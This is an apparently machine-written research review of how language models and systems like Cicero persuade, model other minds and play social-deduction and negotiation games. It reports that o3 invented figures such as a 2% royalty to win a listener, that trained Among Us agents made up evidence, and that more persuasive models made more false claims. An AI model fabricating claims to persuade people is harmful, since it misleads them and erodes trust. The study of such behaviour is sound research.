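Given what the listener knows at first, C scores one point and the others none, so the listener favors C. The persuader wants the listener to choose A. If the listener learns that A raises speed and that C lowers safety, A scores one point and the others none, and the persuader wins. Either fact alone produces a tie. If the listener learns everything, B wins with two points. The persuader therefore has to reveal two facts and withhold others, and the right facts to reveal depend on the listener. Someone who disliked fast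 development would see the fact about A as a reason to reject A.

The persuader can see what the listener knows and likes in the Revealed condition, but has to ask in the Hidden condition. Up to eight messages are allowed, so the persuader has time to ask questions before revealing facts.

The first listener was a program the researchers call a rational bot. It adds up points as above, keeps its earlier choice in a tie, and gives the persuader its information and preferences only when asked. Rhetoric has no effect on it. Unlike the judge, it is naive, because it infers nothing from which facts the persuader chooses to share.

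Revealing facts at random rarely works on the bot. Two of the nine facts help, two spoil the result and five don't matter. After n random draws, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never drawing a spoiler. The second is the chance of having drawn both helpful facts, given that no spoiler came up. Their product is highest, at 7.5%, after six draws.

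OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, played 200 games in each condition, and 124 people together played about as many. In the Revealed condition, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. In the Hidden condition, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and people won 29%.

People did about as well whether or not they could see the bot's knowledge and preferences. Their difficulty seems to have been working out which facts to reveal, which is a small but fiddly calculation. Many of them never won a game, while a few won every game. o3 did the calculation easily but failed when it had to collect the information first. A single ability that helped in both conditions couldn't produce this pattern, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of crossovers.

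In the Hidden condition, o3 did ask about the bot's knowledge or preferences, 4.7 times a game compared with 6.1 for people. But it also revealed 5.3 facts a game, compared with 2.5 for people, and it could not take them back. In one printed game, o3 opened by telling the bot that its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust. The bot disliked both effects, but o3 didn't ask about its preferences until its fourth message.

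### Why the model failed against the bot

The 2025 study has the best evidence on what went wrong, though it tested an older model, o1-preview. Under the standard instructions, o1-preview won at most 20% of Hidden games and 78% of Revealed ones. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people revealed 0.5. The researchers then tried several changes to the Hidden task, running 20 games for each. When the prompt included an example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60%. When it had to choose on every turn between asking something and revealing something, it won 80%, about the same rate as when it could see the answers.

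o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the replies when the format prompted it to ask, but it mostly didn't do so unprompted. Some of these changes made weaker models (GPT-4o and two Llama models) ask much more, in up to 100% of games, but those models didn't win more often. They had also done badly in the Revealed condition, so they probably couldn't have used the answers.

This makes it hard to accept the strongest explanation of o3's failure, that it has no causal model of other minds. The researchers favor a version of that explanation, suggesting that o3 relies on associations between situations and behavior, which are enough when the listener's beliefs are displayed but useless when o3 has to find them out. They concede that limits on multi-step planning or working memory could also explain the result, as could difficulty keeping track of who knows what.

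The bot may also have been an unusually bad match for o3. Language models have learned from a vast amount of conversation in which people volunteer information, but the bot never volunteers any. GPT-4o also had to interpret every message for the bot, and in a sample of 74 messages it overlooked 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact. People faced the same bot and interpreter, so the setup can't easily explain why they did better than o3, unless o3's compressed style was harder to interpret.

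### People as listeners

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. They received assigned preferences and a bonus for choosing the proposal that suited those preferences best. In the third, listeners used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. These are the success rates, with the number of games in brackets:

| Listener | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
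| Rational bot | o3 | 6% (200) | 65% (200) |
| Rational bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People playing a role | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

With human listeners, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition. It got there without finding out more about them. These are the averages per game in the Hidden condition:

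| Listener | Questions by o3 | Questions by people | Facts from o3 | Facts from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| People playing a role | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| People with their own preferences | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Oddly, o3 asked people playing a role more questions when it could already see the answers (2.2 a game) than when it couldn't (0.4).

The researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen given the same facts as each human listener. In the Hidden condition with assigned preferences, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, compared with 51% for the human listeners. Human persuaders' messages would also have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, compared with 34%. The listeners were therefore persuaded mostly by things the bot does not take into account.

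Human listeners differed from the bot partly out of politeness, or something like it. When two proposals were equally good on the facts, the bot stuck with its first choice, while a person could do the persuader a favor without losing anything. In 20% of the games with assigned preferences, listeners chose differently from the bot but equally well. In another 19% they ended up with a better proposal than the bot would have, and they never ended up with a worse one. The incentives in this game sometimes allowed both players to gain, so a listener who gave in hadn't necessarily been fooled.

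Rhetoric probably helped o3 persuade listeners too. The task only states whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect something, but o3 added details. In a conversation about ocean energy, it told a listener that its proposal would pay a 2% royalty into town budgets and raise coastal incomes by 12% in five years. o3 made up both figures. The listener asked several follow-up questions, got equally detailed answers, and chose o3's proposal.

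The researchers' own data only weakly support their suspicion that o3 won by overwhelming listeners with information. In games with human listeners, the number of distinct facts a persuader revealed didn't predict success once the analysis accounted for who the persuader was. In the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with less success. However, the count of facts includes only the nine in the task, not the details o3 invented.

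### Do persuasion and planning come apart?

The researchers conclude that persuasion is separable from planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model of someone's mind to plan how to change it. The evidence comes from the Hidden games, where o3 did much worse than people against the bot but better than people with human listeners. The Revealed games don't distinguish the two abilities, because o3 beat people against every kind of listener, which a single ability could explain.

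The evidence for the second half of that crossover is weak, because the differences of 51% to 34% and 43% to 37% could be due to chance (p = 0.10 and p = 0.58). The researchers also excluded every game in which the listener's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't fit their preferences. That removed 182 of 413 games with assigned preferences and 224 of 422 with listeners' own. In the Revealed games with o3 and listeners' own preferences, it removed 65 of 83, so the 94% in the table is 17 of 18 games.

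When the researchers put those games back, o3's lead over people in the Hidden condition became significant in both experiments (p = 0.048 and p = 0.007), though only the second result survived a correction for the number of tests. Some listeners in the restored games may have favored the persuader's proposal from the start, which would raise everyone's success rate. Still, in all the analyses, o3 was no worse than people at persuading people, even though it did no better than chance at finding out what the bot thought.

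The researchers compare persuaders' success with human listeners to the 7.5% success rate that random disclosure would achieve with the bot. That baseline is too low for humans, because people break ties differently and change their minds for other reasons. Someone who picked again at random among three proposals would choose the persuader's a third of the time. No listeners chose a second time without hearing from a persuader, so the right baseline is unknown. The comparison between o3 and human persuaders doesn't depend on that baseline.

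Another possibility is that o3 modeled its human listeners without asking them anything. The listeners volunteered information, as the researchers point out, and a good persuader might have used it. But if o3 had used it to choose the right facts, those facts would usually have persuaded the bot too, and they didn't.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with a model later than o3. That is a long gap, given that o1-preview's failure in the Hidden condition came from a habit that a change of format removed. Developers now train models to work as agents that gather information before they act, so a current model might well question the bot before trying to persuade it.

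### Changing beliefs without talking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a related test. The models had to bring about a list of beliefs in other characters by moving people and objects between rooms. One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception. Harder goals concern what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combine up to three such goals.

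This is the Sally story turned around, since the model has to cause the false belief. Each of the 600 tasks also had a matching question version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and answered questions about what everyone believed. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Player | Answered all the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
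| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four models at answering questions and the worst at acting. Two older Claude models almost never succeeded at acting. GPT-5's wrong answers to questions about a task barely predicted that it would fail the task. It failed 27% of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong, compared with 20% of all tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers were more predictive, with failure rates of 69% and 53%. All of these models date from 2025.

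GPT-5 chose sequences of actions for their effect on what someone would believe, including beliefs about beliefs, more reliably than the human participants did. This counts against any general claim that language models can't plan how to change a mind. The participants were crowd workers who had passed two practice tasks and used a drag-and-drop screen, so they are a modest standard for comparison.

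But the test never required GPT-5 to find out what a character already thought or wanted, which is the step at which o3 failed. Everybody starts in the same room, characters go wherever the model sends them, and they believe exactly what they have seen. In that respect the tasks resemble the Revealed games, where o3 was also better than people. GPT-5's success also varied more between settings, such as a hotel or a military base, than people's did, which is a little surprising if it was applying one general understanding of belief.

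### Does tailoring help with real opinions?

If a model of the listener matters in ordinary persuasion, telling an AI about its listener should make it more persuasive. The Hidden and Revealed conditions are one test of this. Seeing the listener's knowledge and preferences raised o3's success against the bot by 59 percentage points. When people played a role, the gain was 15 points, which could be chance. When people used their own preferences, the gain was large, but it was no longer significant once the excluded games were added back.

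*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has by far the most data. Its experiments measured how much 19 language models changed the views of nearly 77,000 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference from a control group that had no such conversation.

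In some conversations the model received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, and in others it had been trained on data that also included age, gender, party and other details. This personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

The instructions about how to argue mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two strategies that depend on attention to the listener did worse than the basic instruction. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before arguing.

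Strategies in which the models made more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. The average correlation was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Changes in training or instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is consistent with o3 inventing royalties.

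These results support the dealer with the standard pitch. A fact that weakens one person's opposition to a policy probably weakens most people's, and in that case knowing who is listening has little value under the formula above. The game with the bot is the opposite extreme, because its designers randomly varied the listener's preferences and made the wrong fact ruinous.

The figure of 0.43 points measures only what a file on the participant adds to whatever the participant says during the conversation, so it leaves out what a model might learn from the conversation itself. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than with a single 200-word message. Some of that difference may come from answering the objections people raised, and some may come from having room for more claims. Nobody has separated the two effects, which would require giving some participants the replies meant for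 somebody else.

One method in the study used a crude model of the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the method used the reply with the largest predicted effect out of at least 12. This added 2.3 points for two open Llama models and much less for the strongest commercial ones. The second model predicts how people in general react at that stage of a conversation, which is closer to opponent modeling that counts habits than to reasoning about a particular person's beliefs.

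Two smaller sets of evidence have seemed to favor tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages for people with different personalities and political views, in marketing, politics and health. In the better-known study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either each other or GPT-4, a model from 2023. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

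Participants had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when the opponent was GPT-4 with information about them than when it was a human without that information. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 22% over the same baseline, which was not significant. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, and attributed this to personalization.

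That last comparison contained a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give the corrected figure as a 48.7% rise in the odds (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07). The study therefore leaves open whether personal information helped GPT-4 at all. The estimate is still positive, as in the much larger British study, and both results are compatible with a small benefit from tailoring.

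### Adding belief inference to a persuader

Another way to test whether a listener model helps is to build one into a persuader. Han, Liu and You (2025) did this in *ToMAP*, using a persuader with only 3 billion parameters. The persuader first identifies objections the listener might have to a claim, and a separately trained module predicts how far the listener agrees with each one. It outperformed GPT-4o by a relative 39.4%. However, the listeners were language models, and a module that predicts their reactions may not predict people's reactions well.

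Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on human listeners in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*. Their system runs on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before each reply, it estimates whether the listener is willing, hesitant or unwilling, infers the beliefs behind that attitude, and picks one of nine strategies, such as giving an example or reflecting the listener's feelings. At each step, it looks up similar moments in about 400 annotated conversations.

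On 100 other conversations from the same collection, the system identified the listener's attitude about as well as GPT-5 (72.8% versus 71.6%) and the listener's beliefs much better (54.6% versus 21.8%). The gap on beliefs may overstate the difference in skill. Unmodified Qwen3-8B also scored far above GPT-5, at 38.6%, which suggests that the score depends considerably on phrasing beliefs the way the annotators did. In one published example, the annotators wrote that a man was "uncertain" whether learning about online privacy would help him, and GPT-5 wrote that he thought it unnecessary.

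Six volunteers then talked with the system and with GPT-5 about topics they had chosen themselves. Annotators judged the small system more persuasive than GPT-5 in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. When GPT-5 was instructed to reason step by step, the figures were 42.5% and 36.3%. The annotators rated the replies, and nobody measured whether the volunteers changed their minds.

Even if the small system was more persuasive, the belief inference may not be the reason. The same additions gave it a set of strategies and a library of worked examples, either of which could improve its replies without insight into the listener. Ma and colleagues' live conversations included neither plain Qwen3-8B nor a version with the strategies and examples but no inferred beliefs. The system is also unlikely to have learned from the library the skill that o3 lacked against the bot, since open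 questions make up fewer than 5% of the persuaders' labeled moves.

A more telling experiment would keep the persuader the same and change only what it believes about the listener, as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek. If listeners change their minds just as much when the persuader works from someone else's beliefs instead of theirs, then inferring the listener's beliefs isn't helping it persuade. Whether it helps will probably depend on the subject. Most people may respond to the same facts on a political question, while a supplier deciding whether to accept a lower price may care about a deadline that no other supplier has.

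## Building and training the abilities separately

Engineers can build a system with separate abilities instead of testing whether a language model has them. Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta came close to this with Cicero, a program that plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players exchange private messages before each set of orders and no promise is binding. In 2022 they entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents that they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

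### How Cicero decides what to do and say

Cicero's predictions of other players start from a network that imitates people. Given the board and the conversation so far, the network estimates how likely a person would be to give each possible set of orders. A promise to retreat makes a retreat more likely. Imitation alone is easy to fool, because people break promises when they have enough to gain. Cicero therefore assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. Let τ(a) be the imitation network's probability for action a, u(a) the player's expected score from that action, and λ the weight on human habits. The predicted probability of a is then proportional to

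τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose England has promised to retreat. The imitation network gives a retreat an 80% probability and an attack 20%, but an attack would raise England's expected score by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the odds of an attack are (0.2/0.8) × e, or about 0.68, which makes an attack 40% likely. With λ at 1, the probability of an attack is 22%, close to the imitation network's prediction. With λ at 0.02, it rises to 97%, and the promise hardly matters. Cicero's prediction combines what people usually do after such a message with what this player would gain by doing something else, without classifying the message as a lie or the truth.

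Cicero repeats this calculation for all the players, since each player's best action depends on what the others do. It then chooses the orders with the highest expected score against the moves it predicts, with a small bonus for orders that fit the conversation. The expected scores come from another network, which learned from self-play games that contained no messages. As in the Diplodocus programs, the training included a penalty for straying from human play.

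Before writing to another player, Cicero picks orders for itself and for the recipient, which Bakhtin and colleagues call intents. For itself, it picks the orders it currently plans to give. For the recipient, it considers only orders that this player is likely to give or would benefit from, and picks those that help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intents into a message. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might ask for support there.

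To train this model, the researchers needed intents for nearly 13 million messages from human games. They used another model, trained on conversations that seemed truthful, to infer the orders that each message implied. The orders people gave afterwards were an unreliable guide, because some writers had lied and others had later changed their plans. Experts judged messages written for 126 game situations. With intents, 93% of the messages fit Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the model had only the board and the conversation.

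Finally, Cicero filters out messages that are nonsense or contradict its intents. It also recalculates what everyone would do after reading a message, and drops the message if Cicero's planned orders would then be worth less. This can stop it from warning a player it is about to attack.

Cicero updates its plan after every message, so negotiation can change its moves. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees to a mutual withdrawal, Cicero puts the chance of an English retreat at 85% and pulls its fleet back. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks too. If England asks France to leave Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it too much.

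### Twenty-four games with people

Cicero's league results don't show how much its messages contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people played for over 200 hours in total. They knew that some of their opponents were programs, but not which ones.

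Cicero won 20 of the games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled. For every country, the copies also finished with more supply centers on average than human players did. The gap ranged from 0.2 centers for Italy to 6.9 for Austria.

To study the players' messages, the researchers had to compare them with the players' moves. Annotators converted 8,878 utterances from earlier games into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for who does what to whom. They used the board to work out which unit and place a promise such as "I will support you there" referred to, and recorded it as a support order. The researchers trained a parser on these examples and used it on the new games.

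They counted a broken commitment when a player said they would give an order and then didn't. They counted persuasion when a player suggested an order that the recipient hadn't planned, and the recipient then gave it. People entered their planned orders before each round of talks, and the researchers read Cicero's plans from its intents. These were the results:

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
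|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, or roughly 180 suggestions between people and 560 from Cicero to people. That is enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the gap in persuasion, although many suggestions came from the same few players. The figures for broken commitments are much less reliable because they are based on only 35 messages between people and 53 from Cicero to people, and only about half of the cases that the method flags are real, compared with 81% for persuasion.

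Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has difficulty with deception and persuasion. The claim about deception doesn't follow, because Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero to be largely honest. It bases each message on the orders it plans to give, so its orders should contradict its messages mainly when its plan changes afterward. Nobody knows how well Cicero would deceive people if its designers let it base messages on orders it didn't plan to give.

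Honesty is a weaker explanation for the low rate of persuasion, because a useful suggestion doesn't have to be false. Distrust may explain some of it. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, even though Cicero apparently broke fewer promises. They also admitted to lying in 5.3% of their own messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to people. Some of Cicero's suggestions may have failed only because the recipient had guessed that a program sent them. The same messages might have worked better in the 2022 league, where players had no warning that they might be playing against a program.

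The measure may also undercount Cicero's useful suggestions. A suggestion that matches what the recipient already planned can help the two players coordinate, but it doesn't count as persuasion. Cicero favors such suggestions because it chooses intents by looking for orders the recipient is already likely to give.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which only three copies could exchange messages. Depending on the game, these three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. The most helpful kind of communication added 0.2 supply centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France rather than Russia added 2.8. Cicero's strength against its own copies therefore doesn't come from talking. Talking could matter more with people, since copies with the same planner can predict one another fairly well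 without it.

### What a system with separate parts can prove

Cicero shows that separate parts can do these jobs. One part can choose good orders without writing any text, while another writes sensible messages without working out which orders are good. But a single language model that does both jobs may not divide the work this way, and Cicero's design is not evidence either way.

Even Cicero is divided into a part that decides and a part that writes, rather than into calculation, opponent modeling and persuasion. Its planner predicts what the other players will do, because it can't calculate a best response otherwise, and those predictions require calculating what each player would gain. The planner also makes most of the choices about what to suggest to other players, which is a large part of persuasion. The 24 games are evidence that a program can play very well while persuading people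 less often than people do, but they can't separate the effects of calculation from those of opponent modeling.

Cicero's weakness at persuasion may also come from missing abilities. Its planner accounts only for a message's effect on the current turn's orders, not its possible effect on a relationship over several turns. Its intents also can't represent a plan to ask a question or reveal a fact at the right moment. A persuader who had to ask about a listener's preferences before choosing which facts to share would need these abilities.

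Cicero's modular design makes it easier to control, because its designers can keep it mostly honest by choosing which intents reach the module that writes its messages. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead trains a single model to negotiate without an outside module for strategy. In a model like that, training may be the only way to change one ability without changing the others.

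### Rewarding listening and speaking separately

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a set of rooms while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone discusses it and votes on whom to expel. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or expel the imposter.

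To train listening, the researchers asked each crewmate between messages who the imposter was, and adjusted the model to make the right answer more probable. To train speaking, they rewarded a crewmate for increasing the other crewmates' confidence in the right answer, measured by the change in the total probability that living crewmates put on the true imposter. If three crewmates' probabilities go from 20%, 30% and 40% to 50%, 40% and 40%, the speaker's reward is 0.4.

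Training only on winning and finishing tasks made the crewmates win much more often, but they voted for every player with equal probability. This happened even when training started from a model that could already identify imposters; the model quickly lost that ability. These crewmates presumably won mostly by finishing tasks. A model trained only to listen was good at identifying imposters but had not learned which actions were useful.

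Training can therefore improve either identification or action while the other stays poor. This doesn't meet the test for separate modules described earlier, because training on wins made identification worse instead of leaving it unchanged. But it shows that the win rate can improve without better opponent modeling, even in a game about finding a hidden enemy. The model trained on everything won about twice as often as the one trained on wins alone.

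The results for speaking suggest the opposite. Adding the speaking reward helped only a little, because models that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions usefully. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that training a model to listen indirectly improves how it speaks. The simplest explanation is that a crewmate who has identified the imposter has something useful to say, and a language model can already say it well enough. The gain may then have come from better content rather than more skill at persuasion. The trained crewmates did learn some undesirable persuasion, sometimes making up evidence to get the right player expelled.

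Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also used separate rewards, with newer models. To train reading others, they had a model infer players' hidden teams from a record of the game. In Avalon, a game with hidden good and evil teams, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from about 55% to 78%. To train influence, they had a model play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to direct the votes toward other players. Training raised the share of votes for the Minion's chosen target by 28.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B but only 2.1 for Qwen3-4B.

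The Assassin role in the game Avalon shows how a model can get better at reading other players without getting better at talking to them. If the evil side is losing, the Assassin can still win by identifying which good player is Merlin. A model trained in this role and rewarded only for winning won more often as training went on, while its messages got shorter. It mostly agreed briefly with others during discussions, then made its guess at the end. This is a reasonable strategy for the role, but a model trained this way would probably not have become a better speaker.

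The abilities still depended on each other in full games. Zhang and colleagues had untrained models play the good side in Werewolf, with extra instructions to track hidden roles, to plan their influence on others, or both:

| Model | No extra instructions | Track roles | Plan influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

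Of five models, only Qwen3-4B did worse when it planned its influence without tracking roles, perhaps because it persuaded other players to expel innocent ones. This may be a quirk, but the explanation makes sense for anyone who persuades others based on a mistaken belief. Better persuasion can lower a team's win rate if its opponent modeling is poor, which is a reason not to judge persuasion by wins.

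### Specialists in three games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained copies of a small Qwen3 model by self-play on one game each: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker or a simple trading negotiation. They then tested all three specialists on these games and on three new ones. In Snake, players move around a grid. In Pig Dice, they decide when to stop rolling. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. These are the win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash:

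| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Poker | Negotiation | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Poker | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |

Each specialist was the best of the three at its own game, but some of these gains were narrow. Training on negotiation didn't help at poker, where the negotiation specialist fell below random play's 31.3% win rate. On the new games, though, all three specialists improved by nearly the same amount. Even practice at tic-tac-toe, which involves no talking, raised the win rate in Truth and Deception by 30 points.

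Liu and colleagues use matches between the specialists to argue that each game teaches a distinct skill. In those matches, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the poker specialist's better grasp of probability. But both specialists won about 99% of their games against Gemini, so the gap probably comes from a small habit that matters only when they play each other.

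The gains that all three specialists share may not be strategic either. The untrained model was a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The instruction-following version of the same model won 97.6% of its Pig Dice games and 75.5% of its Truth and Deception games without any game training. Much of what the specialists learned could therefore be how to answer in the right form.

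A similar doubt applies to the study's best-known result, that games improve mathematics. Training on poker alone raised the base model's average on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, from 34.0 to 43.4. A small DeepSeek model that already reasoned well improved only from 60.4 to 61.8 after training on all three games. When Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the three-game training in *Stratagem*, the model's score on one 40-question mathematics contest fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two answers. Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish general methods, such as listing the cases, from rules of thumb that work in only one game.

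### How far the gains spread

The clearest recent case of training that improved some strategic skills and not others comes from *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026). Three sizes of Qwen3 learned three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, first by imitating winning players and then by training on a reward for winning. All three got better ratings across 17 competitive games, with the improvement coming from hidden-role games and, for two sizes, from bargaining. Ratings didn't change significantly in bluffing games or in normal-form games, where players choose from a payoff table as in rock-paper-scissors.

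Social deduction improved, while something closer to pure calculation did not change significantly. Separate abilities would produce this pattern, but so would skills tied to particular kinds of game. The second result may also reflect a change too small for the experiment to detect.

The study also compared two sides of the same games. The majority has to find the hidden players, and the hidden players have to avoid discovery. These are the win rates of the 4-billion-parameter model over six games, before and after training on wins. Gemma was its opponent during training, and Qwen3.8 was new to it:

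| Side | Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model apparently learned a way of finding opponents that works on new ones, but its way of hiding works only against Gemma. This resembles the hide-and-seek experiment, where training helped one role more than the other against an unfamiliar opponent. Better teamwork explains at least part of the majority's gain, however, so the results don't show that opponent modeling transfers and deception doesn't. Copies of the trained model filled every seat on its team, so the majority could improve by sharing information and voting together, which works against any opponent. In Werewolf, the player who can check others' identities revealed the results more often, and the villagers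 voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%.

The gains on new games were also unstable. In three hidden-role games that the model hadn't practiced, its win rate rose from 39.7% to 54.4%, but with further training it fell back to 44.7%. A repeat of the whole run ended at 38.1%, slightly below where it started. Ten shorter runs all ended above the starting point, at 45.8% on average, so some transfer is real. But anyone who tested only one model at one point in training could have concluded either that the skill transfers or that it doesn't.

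The result can also depend on the model being trained. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematics training changed the performance of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. Most experiments on training in strategic games use small Qwen models, so the transfer they found may not occur in other model families or in the largest models.

In negotiation, whether training on one task helps with another seems to depend more on how similar the tasks are than on any general skill. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on six tasks, such as haggling over a price, dividing supplies and scheduling a meeting, and tested each version on all six. Training on one task helped most with tasks of similar structure. Training on a negotiation with many issues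 helped with nearly all the tasks, while training on some tasks that were unlike the rest didn't help with the others.

Some of what the model learned was simple. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations before training and 78% afterwards. In one buying task, its score rose from 0.17 to 0.84 out of 1. A low opening offer helps a buyer in almost any haggle over price, whoever the seller is, but it is no use in negotiating a meeting time.

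Hua and colleagues also trained versions of the model to write down what the other side wanted, choose an action, and then predict the reply. This improved results more than training on the actions alone. Of the two opponent-modeling skills, predicting the other side's next action was associated with better deals, but inferring what the other side wanted was not. A negotiator may be able to do well by knowing that a supplier will accept the next offer, without knowing why.
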